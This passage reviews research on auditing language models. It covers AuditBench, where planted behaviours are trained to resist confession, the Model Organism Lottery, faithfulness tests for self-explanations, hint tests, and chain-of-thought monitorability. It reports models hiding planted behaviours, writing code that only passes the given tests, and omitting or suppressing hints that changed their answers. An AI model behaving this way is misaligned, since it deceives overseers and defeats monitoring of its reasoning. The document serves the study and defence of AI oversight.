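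Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the harsher training. The effect of white-box tools also depended on the training. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest.

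The best tool overall scored 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. A helper model wrote many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. The tool scored over 80% on models trained on documents, but lost most of its advantage on conversation-trained models with the harsher training. Sheshadri and colleagues link this to the training format, since a model that learned from documents reveals its trained behavior when it writes documents. An evaluator who tested only document-trained models would have chosen a tool whose lead came largely from how those models were trained.

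The agent caused some of the white-box failures. On one model, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a good clue to the model's habit of writing code that only passes the given tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A low score can reflect the agent's poor use of an explanation that contained the answer.

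### The same behaviour from seven kinds of training

The easier models in AuditBench may also have shown their behaviours more strongly. A model that flatters in every reply is easier to catch than one that flatters occasionally, regardless of its activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting the same behaviour in several ways and at the same strength.

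The researchers chose three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The base models were OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion parameters. OLMo's developers have published all its training data, so the researchers could rerun one stage of its original training with a small change.

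That stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. In the most realistic of their seven training methods, they altered or added less than 2.5% of the preference pairs and otherwise ran the stage as usual. The other six methods fine-tuned a finished model on preference pairs, conversations or documents, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Including repeat runs and an alternative dataset for the submarine behaviour, they trained 61 models.

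They also trained 96 students, each on responses from a teacher with the other architecture. The students usually showed the behaviour at a rate within a few percentage points of the one they were meant to match. For instance, a Gemma teacher favoured Italian food in 13.6% of relevant answers, and OLMo students trained on its responses did so in 12.0% and 11.5%. So models with very different histories can show a behaviour at similar rates.

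#### Why the strength has to match

Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed its behaviour on 435 relevant prompts. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates for the variants of each behaviour were within about five percentage points of the realistic version's. The cake models trained on documents ended up slightly further below. They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared in unrelated conversations, and that an investigator who read only the model's ordinary answers couldn't guess it. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed this last check, so the main results exclude them.

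Without this matching, an evaluator who got a higher score on one variant could not tell whether its training had made the behaviour easier to read in the activations or only more frequent. The OLMo submarine models show the differences that remain when frequency is nearly constant. The last column gives the probability that the logit lens assigns to words related to the behaviour when it is applied to the change in activations since an earlier checkpoint.

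| Training method | Examples seen | Answers with the behaviour | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the original preference stage | 385,283 | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, mixed | 640 | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 368 | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations afterwards, mixed | 3,040 | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations afterwards, alone | 1,040 | 75.2% | 68.7% |

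The logit lens scored lowest on the model that mentioned submarines most often, and about twenty times as high on the model that was easiest to read. Someone who tested it only on the model in the bottom row would think it worked very well.

#### What changed the scores

Besides the logit lens, Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, steering with activation differences, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They estimated a noise level for most of these methods by scoring models for behaviours they didn't have. Only one of the twelve Gemma variants they tested with a sparse autoencoder scored above this level (0.062 against 0.057), so the comparisons use only the other three methods. Among variants above the noise level, the highest score was between 1.2 and 20.4 times the lowest, depending on the behaviour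 and the method.

The clearest pattern was that the realistic version scored lowest or second lowest for activation oracles and steering, with almost every behaviour and on both base models. The exception was the logit lens on Italian food, where the realistic version scored highest, but no better than noise. The pattern supports the suspicion that organisms made by later fine-tuning are too easy, though a behaviour that researchers insert into 2% of the preference data is still planted.

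The researchers compared the rankings of training methods between OLMo and Gemma four times, and found similar rankings in two comparisons and substantially different ones in the other two. When they replaced the submarine data with examples that a language model had written from scratch, every variant became harder to read, even though the behaviour was just as frequent.

Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. With activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in four cases and easier in two. The matching may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiments, mixing in unrelated data also made the models learn the false facts less well, with the largest effect in Llama 3.2 1B, so some traces may have disappeared because the behaviour itself was weaker.

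Chance in training could explain differences this erratic. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, and the scores barely changed. This is some evidence against chance, but it is limited because the explanation methods had detected little in the cake models to begin with, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on the behaviours that were easier to detect.

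The methods generally did better when they could compare a model with a version from before the behaviour was planted. Developers usually have such a checkpoint, but outside auditors of commercial models usually don't, so their results would probably be even lower than these modest scores.

#### Small models and the proposed remedy

Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that models of a billion parameters can't deceive much, that a liking for Italian food is only a distant proxy for deception, and that they changed only one stage of training. They expect behaviours that a model learns earlier to be harder to find, but they did not test this. Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote much of the training data and also acted as investigator and judge.

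Sheshadri and colleagues address some of these limitations by using 70-billion-parameter models and behaviours closer to real safety concerns. In their study too, the way a behaviour was planted strongly affected whether anyone could find it. Their models were not matched for strength, so neither study is conclusive alone. But each is strong where the other is weak, so the effect of training is probably real and not confined to very small models.

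Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers plant each behaviour in many ways, with different training objectives, data mixtures and base models, and give little weight to the result on any single model. They also recommend matching the strength of the behaviour across variants and reporting it. This is feasible for the six kinds of later fine-tuning, some of which needed only a few hundred examples. The realistic version requires the original training data, which most developers do not release, so for a new closed model, only its developer can build the model organism that would make the hardest test.

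## Faithfulness scores that change with the model's ability

A newer model can get a different faithfulness score from its predecessor even if their explanations are equally faithful. Most tests of self-explanations work only if the model first does something else, such as changing its answer when a researcher adds a word or making an error in its reasoning. A more capable model probably does these things less often, which changes its score.

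### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. The test involves inserting a word into the input and running the model again. If the answer changes, the word seems to have mattered, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. The model's unfaithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the explanation omits the word.

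*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen 2.5 72B on e-SNLI sentence pairs. In one, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the model must decide whether she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model's answer went from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the new word. In the other, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the question is whether he is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" moved the model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". The explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so it failed the test.

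The result depends on how researchers choose the words to insert. Atanasova and colleagues inserted random words, and also trained a second model, the editor, to find words that would change the answer. Explanations left out the random words more often, perhaps because these were rare in the dataset. But the editor found more words that changed the answer, so it exposed more unfaithful explanations in total. An editor trained against one model may find fewer such words for its successor, which would then look more faithful.

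The answer may also change for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can react to changes in spacing, capitalisation or punctuation. If "greyish" changed the answer only because the input was slightly different, it's unclear what a faithful explanation should have mentioned.

The test is still in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each example and treated a lower rate of omissions as greater faithfulness. But a model can get a perfect score by copying its whole input as the explanation, which always includes the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) had already identified this flaw.

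The Counterfactual Test uses only the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanation mentions. It ignores the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless insertions that the explanation mentions. An explanation that copies the input pushes both rates to 1, and longer explanations tend to raise both. Newer, wordier models could therefore do better on the test without revealing more about their reasons.

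Siegel and colleagues proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) as a remedy, which also includes the harmless insertions. They measure each insertion's impact by adding up the absolute changes in the model's probabilities and halving the total. In the museum example, "neutral" fell from 100% to 2.8% and "contradiction" rose from 0% to 97.2%, so the impact was 0.97. The score is the correlation, across all insertions, between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Copying the input no longer helps, because a model that mentions every word mentions the important ones no more often than the others.

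The CCT needs token probabilities, which developers of proprietary models don't always provide. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original Counterfactual Test.

### A lower score for a model that is harder to sway

The phi-CCT is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so a table with four cells is enough to calculate it. Let $k$ be the ratio of insertions that change the answer to insertions that don't. For every harmless insertion, there are then $k$ answer-changing ones:

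| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | $k \cdot TPR$ | $k(1 - TPR)$ |
| Answer stays the same | $FPR$ | $1 - FPR$ |

To get the correlation, multiply the top-left cell by the bottom-right one, subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of all four row and column totals. The subtraction leaves $k(TPR - FPR)$, and after cancelling a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ the result is

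$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(TPR - FPR)}{\sqrt{(TPR \cdot k + FPR)\,((1 - TPR)k + 1 - FPR)}}$$

Suppose a model mentions 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 40% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, $k$ is 1 and the score is about 0.41. If a newer model has the same two rates, but one insertion changes its answer for every 20 that don't, $k$ is 0.05 and the score is about 0.17. The score falls by more than half because insertions change the newer model's answer less often, even though its explanations are just as good at picking out the words that matter.

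Such low values of $k$ do occur. On ComVE, where the model must identify which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. At that value of $k$, the rates in the example would give a phi-CCT of about 0.10.

A low $k$ also favours short explanations. At $k = 1$, a terse model with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1 scores 0.44, and so does a wordy one with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5. At $k = 0.05$, the terse model scores 0.26 and the wordy one 0.17, because almost every insertion is harmless and the wordy model mentions half of the harmless ones. Siegel and colleagues saw the same effect with Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored higher when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones.

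This matters when post-training changes a model's style. Siegel and colleagues compared pretrained models, which imitated human explanations given in the prompt, with instruction-trained versions of the same models. The two versions often had the same trade-off between TPR and FPR, and differed mainly in how much their explanations mentioned. Which version scored higher depended on the dataset. Someone who compared them on a single dataset could have concluded that instruction training makes explanations more faithful, or less, when the main difference was length.

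### F-AUROC and the study of 75 models

Siegel and colleagues built a score from the TPR and FPR alone because neither rate depends directly on how common answer-changing insertions are. They ask a model to explain itself under five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one prompt that doesn't specify a length. Each instruction gives one point on a graph of TPR against FPR. The score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information, to 1.

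For a model with only one point, the area is $(1 + TPR - FPR)/2$. The model in the earlier example therefore scores 0.70 whether $k$ is 1 or 0.05. A model that could produce both the terse and the wordy explanations on request would score higher, at 0.78, because it can give more or less detail as the user prefers.

F-AUROC doesn't remove every effect of ability. If a stronger model ignores most inserted words, the few that still change its answer may be the most obviously relevant ones, such as an adverb that reverses the meaning of the question. Those words are easier to mention, so the TPR could rise for that reason alone. The estimate also rests on fewer cases, since at a rate of 1.4%, only 280 of 20,000 insertions change the answer.

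Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. They could compute F-AUROC only for the 41 instruction-tuned models. Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC. All the faithfulness scores rose with accuracy on the task, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely.

This is broad evidence of a trend, but its cause is still uncertain. The questions mostly have one natural solution. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model may have learned separately to write explanations that people find plausible and to solve such problems in the most accurate way. If people solve them the same way, the explanation will match the model's reasons even though the model hasn't described itself. In support of this, they found that imitations of human explanations scored about as well as the instruction-tuned models' own. The result may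 not carry over to cases where a model has reasons that people would disapprove of.

The test also detects mentions crudely. It searches the explanation for the inserted word or another form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts explanations that mention the word only to call it irrelevant. It also misses redundant reasons, because if the text already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, adding an equally good one will change nothing, even if the model relies on both.

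### The vanishing signal problem

When answer changes become rare, insertion tests become noisy. Some other tests are left with nothing to measure, because they rely on catching a model in a particular failure, such as following a misleading hint without admitting it or making an error in its reasoning. As models improve, these failures become rare, and the tests no longer separate faithful models from unfaithful ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

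*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found that, under ordinary prompts, models sometimes used clearly illogical steps to simplify a problem or justified answers without mentioning a systematic bias behind them. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, though not always. Some of that difference may reflect skill, since a model that can solve a problem properly has less need for an illogical shortcut.

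*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested faithfulness metrics on chains of thought that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. Of the unfaithful ones, 69% led to wrong answers. Guessing "unfaithful" whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696 (0.5 is chance), which matched or beat every purpose-built metric tested. Those metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67 among correct answers, but none did detectably better than chance among wrong ones.

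A change in accuracy alone could shift a faithfulness score. If a new model made half as many errors but was unfaithful at the same rates as before on right answers and on wrong ones, its total unfaithfulness could fall by up to roughly a third. Annotators may add to the effect, because a flawed argument is easier to notice when it ends in a wrong answer.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much an explanation helps a second model, the predictor, predict the target model's answers. The predictor receives a question, the target's answer and a similar question. It predicts the target's answer to the similar question, first without the target's explanation and then with it. For instance, the target might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the similar question might describe a patient who differs only in age. If the explanation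 gives age as the deciding factor, the predictor should predict a different answer for the second patient. This method works even if the target never makes a mistake, as long as its answers vary between patients.

The improvement in the predictor's accuracy is the simulatability gain. Since a predictor that is already right 85% of the time has less room to improve than one that is right 70% of the time, Mayne and colleagues divide by the room available:

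$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}}$$

The Normalized Simulatability Gain divides the increase in a predictor's accuracy when it sees the explanation by the largest increase possible from its baseline. A gain of 6 percentage points from a baseline of 70% gives $6/30 = 0.20$. The same gain from 85% gives $6/15 = 0.40$, which means the explanation has corrected 40% of the predictor's errors. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it scores below 0.

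The division changes how models compare. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the predictors' accuracy by 7.4 points and those from Gemini 3 Pro by 8.1, but Claude's behaviour was easier to predict without explanations, so both models have an NSG of 28.4%. Treating them as equal assumes that correcting a given share of errors is equally hard at any baseline, but the errors that remain at a high baseline are probably harder to correct.

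NSG also becomes less precise as models become more predictable. If the measured gain is off by one percentage point, NSG is off by 0.03 at a baseline of 70% and by 0.20 at a baseline of 95%. The baselines in the study were between 64% and 75%, so this is more of a problem for future models than for the ones studied.

#### What 18 models showed

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors. They took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Except for the dilemmas, which they processed separately, the questions in each pair were real entries from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They used real entries to avoid the odd sentences that random insertions produce.

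NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is far from the largest. These are averages across subjects, which differed widely, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so its explanations made the predictors clearly worse.

Explanations misled all five predictors in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and in about 6 to 9% for the larger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

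A low score can partly reflect the model's inconsistency. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, nobody can predict it perfectly, however honest its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times to estimate the highest NSG each could reach. Qwen 3 32B scored 35.6% against a ceiling of 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% against 91.0%. Their scores were nearly equal, but Qwen reached 46% of its ceiling and Gemma 38%. A new generation of models could therefore score higher or lower on NSG because its answers became more or less consistent.

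#### Self-explanations against other models' explanations

An explanation might help a predictor only because it is a sensible argument for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family explained | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
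|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better than another model's explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models don't write a chain of thought before answering, so their advantage can't come from access to one.

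But the table also shows that an outsider's explanation gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. So any competent model that knows the answer can provide most of what NSG measures. The outsider may be describing the target's reasons correctly, if the two models reason alike, or it may only be reminding the predictor which features usually matter. If NSG rises from one generation to the next, models may therefore be describing themselves better or just writing better arguments. Comparing the advantage of self-explanations over outside explanations across generations would help to separate the two, although that advantage is only a few points.

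### Stopping the reasoning early

The tests so far check whether an explanation describes the model's reasons. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The early-answering test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with little or no reasoning as it does after the full reasoning, the answer was probably already determined before the model wrote the rest.

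They applied the test to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The score is the share of answers that differ from the final answer, averaged over the cut-off points, so a higher score means the answers depend more on the reasoning. The last column below is calculated from the two accuracy figures. If a model is right on 96% of questions with reasoning and on 96% without it, it must be right both ways on at least 92%, and its answers to those questions cannot have changed.

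| Task | Early-answering score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Least possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 0% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 39% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 92% |

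On ARC Easy, then, the model could hardly have got a high faithfulness score, however it used its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its reasoning more for algebra and logic because it couldn't do those tasks without it. But accuracy doesn't fully explain how much the model relied on its reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point.

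Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They treated a higher share as a sign of less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model had a higher share than the 13-billion-parameter model. On six tasks, the 13-billion model scored as more faithful than every other model, including the smaller ones. They concluded that only models of a certain ability, and no higher, produce faithful reasoning on a given task. They also wrote that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful, which is easy to forget when the measure is called "unfaithfulness".

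#### The replication

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested whether this pattern holds for language models in general. They couldn't use the original models, because Anthropic offered only one size at a time and might have updated it since. They used Llama 2, Pythia and FLAN models instead, and at first found similar trends. In Pythia, faithfulness peaked at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2, it fell as the models got larger.

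But small models often pick one letter, such as "A", whatever the question. They give the same answer with and without reasoning, so they seem unfaithful when they are only guessing. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the answer options, counting how often the model picked the same letter again, and dividing the original measure by this frequency.

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each give the same answer with and without reasoning on 70% of questions. The weak model picks the same letter 70% of the time after the options are shuffled, so its corrected unfaithfulness is $0.7/0.7 = 1$. The strong model follows the content of the options, so with four options it picks the same letter after shuffling a quarter of the time, and its corrected unfaithfulness is $0.7/0.25 = 2.8$.

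With this correction, the high unfaithfulness of the smallest Pythia models mostly disappeared. The corrected measure also tracked accuracy closely, with accuracy explaining 74% of its variance, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues rejected the idea that a more accurate model must be less faithful, and advised against using changes of answer to measure faithfulness at all.

Their advice seems sound, although the 74% overstates the case against the original measure. The correction probably creates part of that link. A model that is good at the task follows the content of the options, so it picks the same letter less often after shuffling. This lowers the divisor, which raises the corrected unfaithfulness. The limit on agreement in the table above is a more direct reason for doubt, since it follows from accuracy alone, without the correction.

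*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) still uses early answering. It counts a chain of thought as faithful if the final answer differs from the one the model gives immediately. The paper acknowledges that this shows only whether the reasoning was necessary, and that asking for "only the answer" may itself change how the model behaves.

### Whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully

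*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging result. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were each asked to make a small edit to a text that would change the model's own verdict on it, and the researchers checked whether the verdict changed. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in the success rate. But a model that can turn a positive film review into a clearly negative one will usually change its own verdict, even if it has no access to how it reached the original one. The success rate therefore partly measures skill at writing and classifying reviews.

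Other studies disagree. Mayne and colleagues list one by Parcalabescu and Frank, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), with mixed results for larger models, and a 2025 study by Matton and others with negative ones. The studies described above differ in what they measure, and ability could affect each measure in its own way:

| What the researchers measured | Trend with size | How ability alone could produce it |
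|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning changes the answer | Down above 13 billion parameters on most tasks | A model that knows the answer has no reason to change it |
| Whether explanations mention the inserted words that mattered | Up | Accurate models may solve easy tasks the way people explain them |
| Whether explanations help predict other answers | Up among small models, mixed among large ones | Better models write better arguments |
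| Whether a model can edit a text to change its own verdict | Up | Better models write clearer edits |

Lanham and colleagues appear to disagree with the more optimistic studies mostly because they define faithfulness differently. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation accurately describes the model's reasons. Both trends could be real, because a large model could need no written reasoning to answer a science question and still correctly describe why it chose its answer.

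Differences in definition explain less of the disagreement between Siegel and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better within every family on every insertion score they used, so their choice among those scores can't explain the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily with model size in Qwen 3, but this was not typical of the models they tested. The upward trend they report in Gemma 3 comes entirely from the smallest model's low score. NSG was 17.5% at 1 billion parameters, 36.5% at 4 billion and 34.9% at 27 billion. Among the proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the larger Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

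The two groups used different tasks and different generations of models, and either difference could matter. On common-sense questions, a better model is more likely to converge on the reasons people would give. But there is no single natural way to weigh a list of facts when estimating someone's income, so accuracy probably does less there to make a plausible explanation faithful. Both studies found that very small models explain themselves worst. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops helping above a modest level of ability, and their figures for Gemma fit that.

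Researchers also disagree about what it means when a faithfulness score correlates with accuracy. Siegel and colleagues take the close correlation between F-AUROC and accuracy as a sign that the score contains little noise, while Bentham and colleagues treat a similar correlation as a reason to doubt their measure. The correlation alone isn't enough to show which interpretation is right, because it could appear either if more capable models really were more faithful or if the score measured ability instead. Siegel and colleagues suggest a better kind of test, in which a model can get the best accuracy only by using information it was told to ignore. An accurate model would then have an incentive to hide how it reached its answer, and a plausible explanation would no longer be faithful by coincidence.

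## Chain of thought under changing training

Siegel and colleagues propose a test in which a model does best by using information it was told to ignore. It resembles the hint test that researchers already run on reasoning models, in which they plant a clue to the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Developers change how they train models to reason with almost every release, so the chain of thought can become a better or worse explanation while the test stays the same.

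### Planting a hint

The test asks each question twice, once without a hint and once with one. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an extra line, such as "I'm fairly sure it's C, but what do you think?" If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. It excludes cases where the answer stayed the same, because the chain of thought doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect.

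In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Those figures describe two models from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Its 41,832 runs were enough for each model to answer all 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that relied on consistency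 and 53.9% of those that relied on sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user.

Young concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does. The design can't separate training method from family, because six of the nine families contribute only one model. Young also scores each model only on the questions where a hint changed its answer, so in practice the models are scored on different sets of questions. This is a mild form of the vanishing signal problem.

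#### Two ways of scoring the same text

The range from 39.7% to 89.9% comes from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Young also scored the cases with a pipeline that searches for typical phrases and then consults a panel of three language models. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of cases by Claude's scoring and 98.9% by the pipeline's. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the figures were 81.0% and 71.9%. Which of the two models ranks as more faithful therefore depends on the scoring method.

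Across all the models, three ways of scoring these cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between two of them was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One likely cause is text such as "The user suggests C, so let me check", which mentions the hint without saying that it influenced the answer. Strict judges would call this unfaithful, but lenient ones wouldn't. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% in 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9% in 2026 may therefore be partly due to differences in judging as well as differences between the models.

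The measured acknowledgment rate also depends on which text the judge reads. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and mostly argue for the chosen option. Either way, if the developer hides the reasoning, an evaluator who sees only final answers would get a much lower rate for the same model.

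#### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Angdembay and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem. Given a hint toward B, the correct answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the hint. The hint test counts this as unfaithful, but the derivation may still have produced the answer, with the hint affecting only which derivation the model wrote. Zaman and Srivastava, whom they cite, found that hints can influence the answer through the chain of thought even when the text doesn't mention them.

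This objection is a good reason not to assume that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. The derivation could count as faithful in the causal sense, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. It is still incomplete as an explanation, because a reader couldn't learn from it that the model would otherwise have answered E. The hint test is best understood as measuring whether models disclose an influence, and a low score does not show that the answer was independent of the reasoning.

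### Monitorability as a measurement

Someone who oversees a model may care less about whether its reasoning names every cause than about whether a reader could detect misbehaviour from it. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. The observer, called the monitor, is usually another language model. Guan and others set out a suite of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three kinds it contains:

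- In an *intervention* test, researchers change something in the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a *process* test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- In an *outcome-property* test, researchers can check some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

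The usual score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = TPR \times TNR$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating programs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. A model therefore gains nothing by filling its reasoning with every possible suspicion, a tactic that would have earned a perfect score on the original Counterfactual Test.

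The score can still be measured only if the behaviour occurs. OpenAI treats a result as unreliable if an outcome-property test has fewer than three positive cases, or if an intervention has a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of cases. A better-behaved model may therefore produce too few cases for some comparisons.

The monitor also affects the monitorability score, because a more capable monitor could extract more information from the same text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines monitorability as a property of the model being watched, independent of the monitor's ability. That definition is reasonable, but every measured value still depends on the monitor used.

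### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. It does not directly reward a chain of thought for explaining the answer well.

Earlier work nevertheless found that monitorability often rises early in this training. Xiong and colleagues tested how general the effect is by training two small models on different kinds of data. The models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, could already write long chains of thought. Xiong and colleagues measured monitorability during training, mostly with hints. The table gives the average change in g-mean² for the two models. The early figure is the largest gain over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the late figure is the further change from that peak in the next 500.

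| Training data | Early change | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

On average, monitorability rose early with every kind of training data and then mostly levelled off, but it fell in some cases. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. The method of calculation probably also exaggerates the slowdown, because it compares later measurements with the highest earlier one, which tends to be high partly by chance.

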